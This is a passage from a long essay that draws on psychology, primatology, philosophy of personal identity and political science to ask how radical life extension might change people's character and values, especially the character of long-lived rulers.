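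If the theory is right, the woman of 200 whose time horizon never shrinks might never turn from exploring to savouring.

### Imagining twenty more years

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz tested the theory in 1999 by asking people to choose whether to spend a free half hour with a close relative, a recent acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common, or an author whose book they had read. Older people favoured the relative, while younger people spread their choices more evenly. The older people's preference disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine that their doctor had told them of a medical advance that would let them live about 20 years longer than they expected, in fairly good health.

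The effect also works in reverse. In an earlier experiment, young people who imagined soon moving far away alone chose familiar company much as older people did. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz found a similar pattern when they surveyed people in Hong Kong before its return to China in 1997. As the handover approached, younger residents came to prefer familiar company as much as older ones did, although only a period of their lives was ending.

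The imaginary phone call comes unusually close to an experiment on life extension, but it promised health as well as time. A woman of 80 who pictures 20 good years ahead may choose the author because she imagines having the energy to talk to a stranger. Twenty extra years would also give her only roughly the prospects of a 60-year-old, far from those of someone who expects to live for centuries.

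The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a larger test. In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) asked four separate samples of Americans, 1,848 people in total, almost the same question and recorded how many chose the relative.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020, first wave | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020, first wave | 65% | 67% | 72% |
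| March 2021, vaccines available | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, vaccines available | 51% | 63% | 71% |

Jiang and Carstensen registered their prediction in advance. They found no significant age difference in 2020 and a clear one in 2021, and concluded that people's preferences depend more on their time horizons than on their ages.

The figures support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. The youngest and oldest groups still differed by 11 and 7 percentage points in 2020, compared with 15 and 20 points in 2021. With samples of these sizes, the average gap would change that much by chance about one time in ten. Young people's choices in April 2020 also have a simpler explanation. The relative on offer was one they had "not recently seen", and lockdowns had just separated many of them from their parents, so they may have missed their families without thinking about death.

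### Advertisements and insults

In 2003, Fung and Carstensen used the same imaginary medical advance to study advertisements. Older people preferred slogans about love and special moments to slogans about discovering new things, and remembered the emotional slogans better. When they imagined living 20 years longer, their preference for the emotional slogans fell to the level of younger people.

Later studies of advertising often had different results. Sudbury-Riley and Edgar, in *Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, showed 2,550 members of a British shopping scheme pairs of advertisements for a real home-improvement chain. Of the people over 50, 63 per cent preferred the factual furniture advertisement to the emotional one, compared with half of those under 50. Advertisements for lighting and gardening gave similar results. Even among over-50s who felt much older than they were, most preferred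 the factual version. These results are the opposite of what the theory predicts, although only about 1 per cent of those invited took part, and participants rated the factual versions as only slightly more factual.

In *Age differences in preference and memory for advertisements*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason for the conflict. They showed 228 Chinese adults advertisements for ordinary foods, such as milk and cherries, and for health products, such as fish oil. The older adults preferred factual advertisements for the health products but showed no clear preference between kinds of advertisement for the ordinary foods. Someone with high blood pressure has a practical reason to read about fish oil, even if they think they have little time left.

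The theory also predicts that older people will surround themselves with pleasant company. In *Do older adults construct more emotionally gratifying social environments than younger adults?* (Rolison and Lamarche, 2022), participants solved word puzzles alongside ten simulated players. Five always praised the participant's efforts and five always insulted them, with comments such as "atrocious". Older adults who began with all ten on their team kept more players of both kinds than younger adults did. When older adults had to build a team from nothing, they were more likely to leave out the insulting players, although those players were just as good at the puzzles.

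An ageing ruler who chose new advisers in this way would hear less criticism. If a shrinking time horizon causes the preference, a ruler with centuries ahead might tolerate critics better. But Rolison and Lamarche compared people of different ages and didn't alter how much time those people thought they had left.

Other experiments suggest that time horizons do have an effect, but one that is easily disrupted. In *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults*, a limited future made both age groups favour close companions over knowledgeable ones, except when they were mentally tired.

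### Emotional meaning and moral concern

Researchers often say that people with little time left pursue "emotionally meaningful" goals. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed how studies since 1992 had measured such goals. The most common measure was a preference for positive things over negative ones, and another common one was a preference for people one is close to. A man could score highly on both by spending his days with his grandchildren and never reading the news, so high scores don't necessarily show moral progress.

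Choosing a sister's company over a stranger's also has little to do with how one treats strangers, though a preference for familiar company can become nepotism in powerful people. Longer time horizons might weaken that preference, since people who expected to live for centuries would have more reason to meet outsiders and learn from them. That is a reason to doubt that they would become set in their ways, although after 200 years they might learn less from each new person they met.

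*Future Time Perspective* cites a classic experiment in which student priests on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan were far less likely to help a man slumped in an alley if they were in a hurry. The extra time that made them kinder was only a few minutes, though, and hurrying to an appointment is very different from having a limited lifespan.

It is also unclear whether the calm of old age depends on feeling that little time is left. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge that in several studies, people who felt they had less time left were no happier, and were sometimes less happy. If older people are calm for some other reason, such as having learned what upsets them, a long-lived person could be calm too.

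### Ageing chimpanzees

Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2020) asked whether an animal needs to know that its time is limited to become choosy about company. They used 78,000 hours of observations, made between 1995 and 2016, of 21 wild male chimpanzees in Uganda aged 15 to 58. They counted two chimpanzees as mutual friends if each preferred to sit near the other, and as one-sided friends if only one did. A typical 15-year-old had 2.1 one-sided friends and 0.9 mutual ones, while a typical 40-year-old had 0.6 and 3.2. Older males also spent more time alone, and were friendly more often and aggressive less often.

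Nobody knows exactly what chimpanzees understand about death, but they almost certainly don't estimate how many years they have left. The study therefore raises the possibility that something else makes old humans selective too.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* followed female monkeys and found that they became more selective about their companions as they aged, much as humans do. *The ecology of ageing in wild societies*, a review, lists similar reports on marmots, red deer and killer whales. But *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* found that the social circles of wild macaques shrank with age without the monkeys becoming more selective. An old monkey may therefore have few companions because it chose to drop the others or because it lacked the energy to keep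 up with them.

Whether a person who didn't age would narrow her social circle depends on why old chimpanzees become selective. If the cause is declining energy, she would keep a wide circle of acquaintances. If they are selective because they have had decades to learn which companions return a favour, she might narrow her circle even with a thousand years ahead of her. The chimpanzee findings suggest that a sense of time running out is only one cause of selectivity. They don't disprove the human experiments, in which imagining more time did change what people chose.

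### Patience

People with more time left might also care more about the distant future. Psychologists test this by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. People usually discount delayed rewards, meaning that they treat them as worth less the longer they have to wait. One common formula is:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)^s

Here k is the rate of discounting and s adjusts the shape of the curve. If s is 1 and k is 0.1 per year, $1,000 in ten years is worth $500 today. If k is 0.05, it is worth $667, so a lower k means more patience.

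*Discounting of delayed rewards across the life span* (1999) found that older people were more patient, discounting delayed rewards less than younger people did. Later studies had conflicting results. Kendra Seaman and colleagues (2022) combined 37 of them, covering more than 100,000 adults, and found no clear relationship between age and discounting.

That is surprising, because old people have a good reason to be impatient. An American man of 80 has about one chance in three of reaching 90, so if he cared only about himself, he should value $1,000 in ten years at no more than about a third of $1,000 today. The long-lived woman would have a 99 per cent chance of collecting the money. Yet people with little time left don't seem clearly less patient than people with plenty, at least over the delays of days to a few years that psychologists usually study.

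This weakens the argument in *Longevity Induces Virtue* that people with more life ahead would behave more prudently. Patience also doesn't imply kindness, since a ruler who gave more weight to the distant future might protect the climate or spend 80 years preparing a conquest.

### Changing one's own personality

People can make themselves calmer or more organised without waiting for age to do it. Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley (2016) asked 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70 whether they wanted to change their personalities. At every age, most wanted to become more conscientious, more emotionally stable, more extraverted, more agreeable and more open, though older people wanted somewhat less change.

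Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well the same question about them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and sociability, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait the person already had. People's wishes to become more moral also depended less on how much room they had to improve than their wishes to change other traits did, so a person who lacks compassion may see no particular need for more.

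Wanting to change does little unless people act on it. Hudson and colleagues (2019) gave students weekly challenges, such as talking to a shop assistant or tidying a desk. Students who completed more of them changed more in the direction they wanted, but accepting challenges without doing them did no good.

Psychotherapy also changes personality, often unintentionally. Brent Roberts and colleagues (2017) pooled 207 studies of therapy and other interventions, which lasted about 24 weeks on average. Emotional stability rose by 0.57 SD and agreeableness by 0.15 SD. Even the gain in agreeableness is about two-thirds of the rise that Wright and colleagues found between the ages of 15 and 90. But many participants sought help when they felt at their worst, so part of the gain in stability was probably recovery from illness.

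Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone app on 1,523 adults, most of whom were not patients. Each picked a trait to change and received daily coaching for three months. Afterward, people who had wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 SD higher on it, and people who had wanted less rated themselves 0.58 SD lower. Changes were larger among people using the app than among others waiting to start, and they were still present three months later. But friends and relatives noticed a change only in people who had tried to increase a trait. Some people who tried to reduce a trait, such as worrying, may have rated themselves lower because they wanted to believe that their effort had worked.

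About three-quarters of the participants chose to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted, so at most about a quarter chose to become more agreeable.

People who work on becoming more agreeable may also improve in other ways. In a later four-month trial, Hudson found that students who completed exercises meant to make them more agreeable also scored lower on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The students rated themselves. They had also volunteered, and few people who enjoy manipulating others would complete a four-month program to change that.

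Tests of generosity are harder to fake than questionnaires. Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) gave about 300 adults nine months of mental training in three parts: attention, compassion, and understanding other people's points of view. Only the compassion training made people more generous in tasks such as donating to charity. Most studies in this area are much weaker. Ute Kreplin and colleagues (2018) reviewed randomised trials of meditation and found that compassion increased only when one of a study's authors had taught the course or the comparison group had done nothing.

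Drugs can alter moral choices more quickly. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) asked 175 healthy adults how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. People who had taken a placebo gave up more to protect the stranger than themselves. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, raised both amounts. People who had taken levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, would pay no more for the stranger than for themselves. This hints that reversing the loss of dopamine with age could make some people slightly less considerate, though one dose in young volunteers is weak evidence about the effects of decades of treatment.

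Current methods can therefore make willing people somewhat calmer and more organised within months. There is less evidence that they make people kinder, and hardly any about people who don't want to become kinder.

### The traits people would rather keep

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of which traits young, healthy people would take a drug to improve in themselves. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental traits, and empathy and kindness as the most. They worried mainly about authenticity.

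According to the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009), people who refuse a drug for empathy are not necessarily refusing to become more empathetic, because most people see a moral difference between taking a pill and making an effort. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) found support for this in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*. They asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully who could become more empathetic by taking a daily pill or playing a daily video game for four weeks, and people were more comfortable with the game.

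Readers of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested other explanations for the reluctance. Asking for a kindness pill means admitting that one is unkind, which is more embarrassing than admitting to a bad memory. People may also think they are already kind enough, or fear that others would take advantage of them if they were kinder.

The objection about pills is good, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Goodwin never mentioned drugs and their participants still put moral traits near the bottom of the list. The other explanations are more worrying in a powerful person. A dictator surrounded by flatterers has good reason to think he is kind enough, and he may be right that mercy would be dangerous to him.

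The reluctance is also easy to overcome. When Riis and colleagues advertised a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, instead of as improving them, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. The same advertising could sell a drug that made people more ruthless or more loyal to their leader, as well as one that made them kinder.

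Some people will refuse any enhancement. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, described an imaginary technology to each of 5,556 American adults, varying whether it improved appearance, health or productivity. About 53 per cent said they would use it. For health or productivity improvements, 28 per cent said no however large the benefit, and respondents refused more often when the technology was meant to enhance healthy people than when it was meant to restore a lost ability. The survey did not cover moral traits, and people often change their minds about a technology once their neighbours have it. But if a minority kept refusing for a long time, the people who altered themselves most would also be unusually willing to do so.

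### What people would do with the power to edit themselves

Enhancement would probably first help people pursue the aims they already have. People in the surveys were most willing to improve their memory, energy and concentration, and improvements in these are useful to both doctors and torturers. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that being kinder gets in the way of most goals other than kindness.

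Many people would benefit from greater self-control. A drug that increased it might have let the young offenders in the Sheffield study act on their conventional aims years sooner, but it would also make a cruel man more dangerous.

Editing could also make people less alike. Suppose one person is half an SD more compassionate than average and another half an SD less, and both are content with their own character. If each edit moves them 10 per cent further from the average, ten edits widen the gap from 1 SD to about 2.6 SD, while the average stays the same.

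Whether people would use such tools to improve their values depends partly on which values they start with. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. By the same reasoning, a man who enjoys domination should refuse a pill for compassion, since it would lead him to give up something he wants.

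Real people are less consistent than this. Many smokers wish they didn't want cigarettes, and people with a bad temper often wish they didn't have one. John, the young burglar in Sheffield who felt no remorse, still wanted to be trustworthy. Someone like him might take a pill for honesty to gain other people's respect, and end up caring about honesty itself.

The inconsistency can also lead people, through a series of small changes, to values they would have rejected at the start. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to become 1 per cent more willing to murder. Gandhi might accept, intending to give the money to a good cause, but he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when the second offer came, and less still by the third. A person who could edit their character for centuries would face many such offers, for example a little less guilt in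 exchange for better sleep before a difficult decision.

Someone who saw this danger might use the same technology to keep their values as they are. Hanson suspects that people resist improving beliefs that are central to their identity, just as they resist improving central traits. No survey has asked people whether they would pay to make their moral convictions permanent, but many would probably see it as protecting themselves, and it would stop good changes as well as bad ones. (A ruler who did it could bring about value lock-in.)

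People could also change other people's personalities. The parents in Specker and colleagues' story decide on treatment for a 13-year-old, and a government could do the same for its soldiers or prisoners. If agreeable people are also more obedient, as Bègue and colleagues' experiment suggests, a ruler might want his officials to become more agreeable even if he didn't want to become so himself.

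## Extending measured change to centuries

*Sixteen going on sixty six* reports on American high-school students who were retested 50 years later, and is one of very few studies to cover so much of a life. Predicting the character of a 500-year-old therefore requires extending a curve to ten times the length of the best data, and curves that match for 50 years can differ completely after that.

### Averages can't keep rising

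Suppose the average score for kindness rises by 0.01 SD a year. That rate is believable. It adds up to only half an SD in 50 years, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu's estimate for universalism was about twice as high. Over 900 years it adds up to 9 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in nine quintillion would score that far above today's average, so the typical 900-year-old would be kinder than anyone who has ever lived.

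A questionnaire couldn't record such a rise. On a scale from 1 to 5 with an average of 3.8 and an SD of 0.6, someone who gave the kindest possible answer to every question would score 2 SD above average, and the typical person would reach that score in 200 years. Falling averages have the same problem. A decline of 1 to 2 per cent of the original score per decade, roughly what Graham and colleagues found in middle-aged and older people, would remove 90 to 180 per cent of that score in 900 years.

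The change must therefore level off, reverse, or depend on events that don't go on for ever. One curve that levels off is:

rise after t years = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

L is the most the average can rise, and h is the number of years it takes to cover half the remaining distance. Here is that curve with L = 1 SD and h = 50, next to a steady rise of 0.01 SD a year.

| Years | Steady rise (SD) | Levelling off (SD) |
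|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 900 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.08 SD in the first 70 years, and a wrong assumption about how society changed in that time could easily hide a gap that small. Real personality traits seem to level off sooner than this, because most of the gains come before 40. But we can't infer from a plateau between 40 and 60 whether a trait would stay level for another 400 years in someone who never grew old.

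### Permanent and fading parts of a personality

The subjects of a long-lived ruler would also want to know whether he will still differ from other people in the ways he does now. A simple model divides the differences between people into a permanent part and a part that fades. The correlation between two sets of scores t years apart, once researchers have removed the noise in the questionnaire, is then:

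r(t) = s + (1 − s)a^t

Here s is the permanent share, and a is the yearly stability of the remaining, fading part, meaning its correlation from one year to the next. Two very different versions of the model give nearly the same answer after 50 years.

| Years between tests | Nothing permanent (s = 0, a = 0.99) | Half permanent (s = 0.5, a = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.772 |
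| 50 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.524 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.500 |

A large study could detect the gap of about 0.05 at 20 years if researchers knew exactly how noisy its questionnaire was. But noise lowers every correlation, so a small error in estimating the noise could hide much of the gap.

The two versions differ greatly after 500 years. If scores follow a bell curve and the average stays the same, a man who is 2 SD less compassionate than average at 30 has about a 6 per cent chance of being more compassionate than average after 50 years in either version. After 500 years, his chance is 49 per cent if nothing is permanent, close to the 50 per cent for a person picked at random, and 12 per cent if half is.

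Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, illustrate the same difficulty with real data, a set of adult correlations averaging about 0.65 that Costa and McCrae had used to argue that personality doesn't change in adulthood. One curve that fits those correlations eventually falls to zero, and another levels off near 0.55.

Fraley and Roberts reanalysed 3,218 correlations from 124 samples, with 50,207 participants in all, to test whether the link between early and later personality keeps weakening over time or levels off. For neuroticism, the correlation between scores at age 1 and scores at later ages fell at first but seemed to level off at about 0.2 to 0.3.

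They then built a model in which a person's score each year depends on last year's score, last year's surroundings, a constant such as the person's genes, and chance. The surroundings depend partly on the person, since sociable people seek out company. The best-fitting version was:

score = 0.35 × last score + 0.35 × last surroundings + 0.33 × constant + chance

surroundings = 0.35 × last surroundings + 0.35 × last score + chance

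With these weights, an adult's score eventually correlates with the constant at about 0.715, so two adult scores would correlate at 0.715², or about 0.51, however many centuries separated them. Without the constant, the model's typical error rose from 0.19 to 0.25. This is moderate evidence that part of neuroticism is permanent, but the correlations came from people aged 1 to 30. The data also contained no measurements of surroundings, so Fraley and Roberts had to assume that four of the weights were equal.

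The model could also explain why adults' personalities are more stable than children's without assuming that people become more rigid. By adulthood, the constant has had years to take effect, and people have settled into surroundings that suit them. If that is the whole explanation, giving an old person a young brain wouldn't make her personality easier to change.

In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) developed another model that separates permanent from temporary differences, and used it to combine many long-term studies. According to Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, the permanent share was about 70 per cent of the differences that remain after removing noise. If that held for compassion, the man in the example would have about one chance in 40 of being above average after 500 years.

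Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) acknowledges that three rounds of testing can't show whether stable factors exist. It discusses 20-year correlations of 0.72 to 0.85, which rise to at least 0.83 after correction for noise. If there are no permanently stable factors, these correlations imply a yearly stability above 0.99, compared with an older estimate of 0.98. This small difference compounds over a century, after which a yearly stability of 0.99 leaves a correlation of 0.37 and 0.98 leaves only 0.13.

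All these estimates are for personality traits. The rough figure for values, 0.83 over 11 years in the Dutch panel, is consistent with either a permanent core or slow, complete replacement.

### What "permanent" means after 50 years of data

Something that fades slowly enough looks permanent in any study we could run. With a yearly stability of 0.999, the correlation is still 0.95 after 50 years, but it falls to 0.61 after 500 and 0.37 after 1,000. Genes would stay the same for centuries unless someone edited them, but other candidates for the constant might change. Fraley and Roberts point out that the constant could be in a person's surroundings instead, and the model would make the same predictions. A man may be haughty at 20 and at 70 because he was rich the whole time, and over 500 years he could lose the money.

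Both versions in the table also assume that people remain about as different from one another as they are now. If personality drifts freely, with nothing pulling people back, small changes accumulate as a random walk. In both versions, a typical person's score has moved by about 0.9 SD after 50 years. If scores drifted freely from then on, the typical change after 500 years would be 2.8 SD, compared with 1.4 SD if nothing is permanent and scores stay within today's range, and 1 SD if half is permanent. A drifting population would include many people who were kinder than almost anyone alive today, as well as many who were crueller.

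### What could stop change or start it again

A woman of 200 could begin a fifth career or a third family, and these new roles might change her personality again. But according to W. W. Norton's *Principles of Personality Continuity and Change*, people also choose roles that suit them and try to act in line with how they see themselves. Their surroundings can then strengthen the traits they already have. For example, a quarrelsome lawyer who becomes a politician would have little reason to grow less quarrelsome, because politics also suits that trait.

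Fraley and Roberts describe how people keep themselves from changing by choosing their company, interpreting events to fit what they already believe, and provoking reactions that confirm it. When Fraley and Roberts removed these influences from the model, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores fell much faster. Chance events such as a lost job, a death or a forced move make people more likely to change. A ruler can choose nearly all his company, and nobody can make him redundant, so he may have more of the influences that keep people the same and fewer of those that change them.

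Memory could matter too, though the evidence is little more than anecdote. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *Harold Macmillan the fragility of memory*, Macmillan, the former British prime minister, describes how his memories of recent events, and even of the main events of middle age, faded while those of his childhood and youth became more vivid. If very old people forgot in this way, a 500-year-old man might still remember the grievances he had at 18 but forget four centuries of reconsidering them. If he lost his oldest memories first, he would forget those grievances but could form new ones.

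Macmillan had an ageing brain, and a treatment might prevent that kind of forgetting, but it might not prevent slow thinking. Michael Ramscar of Tübingen University, quoted by the blog The Pig's Arms, argues that old people think more slowly only because they have stored more information. That is hard to defend as the whole explanation, because so many old people have diseased brains. But if stored information plays any part, a healthy 500-year-old could think slowly too.

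Changes in the surrounding culture would make smooth curves even less useful. Someone born in 1700 and still alive today would have lived through the abolition of slavery in most of the world and two world wars. Their attitudes might depend more on those events than on their age, and nobody could predict their future attitudes without knowing what will happen in the next century.

Deliberate preservation differs from these influences because it may be irreversible. Suppose a technology lets people make their values permanent, and each century one in ten of those who haven't yet used it does so. After 1,000 years, about 65 per cent will have used it. Some will have done so after long reflection, but others will have done so during a bad decade and be unable to reverse it.

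### Methuselah

If change does continue, a man who was cruel at 30 might be kind at 900. Perhaps a different man would have replaced him by then, so gradually that nobody noticed, even though it would be natural to call him reformed.

The philosopher David Lewis took this possibility seriously in his essay "Survival and Identity" (1976), using the example of the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. In *Personal Identity*, Harold Noonan describes a Methuselah who at 900 has no memories of what he did at 24 and none of the ambitions, interests or character traits he had then. He changes very little from one year to the next, but Lewis thought a theory of identity should make him "a different person after one and one half centuries or so".

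In *Survival and Identity*, Uzquiano proposes that a person consists of brief person-stages, such as you this afternoon, joined by memories, intentions, lasting traits and other mental links. On this theory, a person is the largest possible collection of stages in which every stage has the right mental relation to every other.

For simplicity, suppose that Methuselah's stages have this relation whenever they are no more than 137 years apart. One person then lasts from age 30 to 167, and another from 120 to 257. Methuselah's stage at 150 belongs to both, but no single person includes his stages at both 30 and 257.

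Noonan points out that, on this theory, two people must at some time be in the same place, thinking the same thoughts. In any two successive years, one person is surely present in both, so if no person lasts the whole 900 years, one of them must at some point overlap with the next.

Lewis had already accepted overlaps of this kind for an imaginary person who splits in two. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he argues that two people who share a stage also share its thoughts, so neither can wish separately for his own survival. They can only wish together that at least one of them survives or that both do, and Lewis thinks their wish to survive is mainly the first. This answer is consistent, but it is a lot to accept just to say that an old man has changed.

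In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit distinguishes connectedness, the direct links between two times in a life, from continuity, an overlapping chain of such links. Methuselah at 900 remembers being 850, and at 850 he remembered being 800, so the chain can reach back to his youth even without a direct link. If the chain is enough, it is easier to count him as one person throughout his life. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the standard psychological theory requires only the chain, while Lewis also requires direct links.

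Parfit thinks that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one matters less than how much of the earlier person is left. This connectedness, unlike identity, comes in degrees, and it already weakens within ordinary lives. He therefore argues that it isn't irrational to care less about your distant future when fewer of your present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. A young ruler who accepted this might care more about finding a successor who shared his ideals than about living to 900. He might also try to keep his ideals from changing, so that he would still hold them at 900.

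Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), doubts that mental links are all that matters in survival, partly because of a case Parfit devised. You have taken a sleeping pill that will erase your memory of the half-hour before you fall asleep. If memory is the only link that counts, the pill should trouble you as much as a fatal poison, because no later self will remember you as you are in that half-hour. It obviously shouldn't trouble you that much, and Gustafsson concludes that the continued existence of the brain must play some part. On that view, the cruel man of 30 has more reason to care about the man of 900 than his lost memories suggest, although the pill erases only half an hour of memory, which is a much smaller loss than a whole character.

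The answer could affect punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the common view that we may hold someone responsible for an act only if that same person did it. Under Lewis's theory, this view would clear Methuselah at 900 of a massacre he ordered at 30. But few victims who had lived as long as he had would accept that they, too, were no longer the people he wronged.

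People living under a 900-year-old ruler could mostly ignore the puzzle, since their safety depends on what he wants now. It matters more for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what someone would want if they were more the person they wished to be, because centuries of drift might make the ruler kinder without making him the man he had wished to become.

### The Makropulos dilemma

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody should want to live for ever. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She eventually refuses the elixir and dies.

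The argument is a dilemma. If your character stays the same, you will eventually run out of things that make life worth living for someone with that character. If your character changes enough to prevent this, it is unclear why you should look forward to the result. The future person may not be you, and even if they are, their life may have nothing to do with what you care about now.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, never wear out if we leave enough time between them. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* also concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither side has firm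 grounds, and doubts that the debate is coherent.

The bet is less risky for radical life extension than for immortality. Williams was writing about endless life, and "eventually" could mean 300 years or 30,000. Someone who could stop the treatment at any time could try another century and then decide whether to continue.

The dilemma also leaves out people who change in some ways and stay the same in others. If around half of what makes people's characters differ is permanent, a woman might keep her warmth and stubbornness for centuries while her projects came and went. She could want new things and still recognise herself. But the correlations can't establish this, because they measure only whether people keep their rank relative to others on a few traits. Someone could stay the most stubborn person in the country for 500 years and lose every memory and loyalty she started with.

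Under Williams's first alternative, a very long life could also make people less kind. Elina has had three centuries of experience without ageing, and it has left her indifferent to other people. She is fictional, and no study has followed anyone for nearly that long, but the data don't rule out such a change. A ruler in her condition might step down out of boredom, or might stay in office and stop caring what happened to anyone else.

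## Ageing leaders and the dispute over rulers who live for centuries

Few of the offenders, students and survey volunteers in studies of ageing ever held much power. Political scientists can check whether old rulers are gentler than young ones, at least towards other countries, using records of rulers' birth dates, terms in office and international disputes going back to the nineteenth century.

### Old leaders and war

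In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), Horowitz, McDermott and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairings of countries between 1875 and 2002 for militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Older leaders were more likely to start and escalate such disputes, and the effect of age was largest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. In personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government, the risk of conflict instead fell as the ruler aged, relative to other kinds of regime.

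That exception is encouraging, since a ruler who stayed in office for centuries would probably run a personalist regime. But a dictator still in office at 75 has usually avoided the kind of war that gets dictators overthrown, so he may have been cautious all along. The general finding has a similar weakness, because voters who expect a war may prefer an experienced old leader. If the war then comes, the leader's age may not have caused it.

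Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, addressed the second problem by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages. The winner of such an election is close to random, so countries that narrowly elected the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected the younger one. Countries where the older candidate won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature. Leaders in those positions have more freedom to act on their own inclinations.

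This design deserves more weight than the earlier correlations, which its results contradict for democracies. But it can't show why the older candidates kept the peace. Even when chance decides between a candidate of 68 and one of 44, the two also differ in generation, length of career and life expectancy. A 300-year-old ruler with a young body would have many times the older candidate's experience, but even more years ahead than the younger one.

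### Years in office

Age and time in power are different things. A king crowned at 18 has ruled for 22 years by the time he is 40. Potter (2007), in *Does Experience Matter?*, found that the United States becomes less likely to get into an international crisis as a presidential administration gains time in office. Worldwide research had found that a leader's age affected the risk of a militarised dispute but experience did not. *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises*, also by Potter, attributes the disagreement to the difference between a "crisis" and a "dispute".

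Leaders who answer to voters seem to start fewer violent disputes the longer they stay in office, while autocrats seem to start more. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, analysed monthly records of leaders in 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New democratic and autocratic leaders started disputes at similar rates. By their estimates, an autocrat's odds of starting a violent dispute in a given month are about 70 per cent higher after ten years in office than at the beginning, and a democratic leader's are about 40 per cent lower.

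Democratic and autocratic leaders age at the same rate, so ageing alone can't explain why they diverge. Valenzuela Correa and Smith explain it by the consequences a leader would face after a failed war. The British prime minister Anthony Eden resigned after the Suez Crisis of 1956, about 18 months into the job. Saddam Hussein had been in power for more than a decade when an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, and he kept his post because his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. On this account, a long-serving autocrat may want exactly what he wanted in his first year, but he can now pursue it with less risk of losing power if he fails.

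The same equation also shows how little we can learn from these data about rule lasting centuries. It fits a curve with one bend up and one bend down. Autocrats' risk of starting a violent dispute peaks at about 11 years in power and drops below its starting level after about 25. It then rises again, until by the hundredth year the equation predicts a violent dispute nearly every month. These estimates are not credible beyond the first couple of decades, because very few autocrats last longer.

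How a ruler treats his or her subjects matters more for most of them than foreign policy does. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita used data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019 and found that government gets worse the longer a leader stays in office. Leaders provided fewer public services that benefit everyone and relatively more opportunities for corruption among their backers. They restricted the press more, and torture became more common. Freedom of assembly fell by about 0.2 standard deviations between a leader's first and tenth years, while moving from a regime that depends on few supporters to one that depends on many raised it by 1.2 standard deviations.

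Many of these results could arise because rulers who repress people from the start may stay in power longer. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself, the results for assembly and torture remained, while the others were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

Their explanation is also about security. A new leader owes his position to people he may not trust. Fidel Castro removed two of his 21 original ministers before the end of 1959 and four more in 1960, and Kim Jong-un ousted the uncle who had helped bring him to power. Supporters who fear the same fate need generous rewards to stay loyal. Once the purges slow down, those who remain expect to keep their positions, so they defend the leader more readily and accept smaller rewards. He then has less reason to buy off the public.

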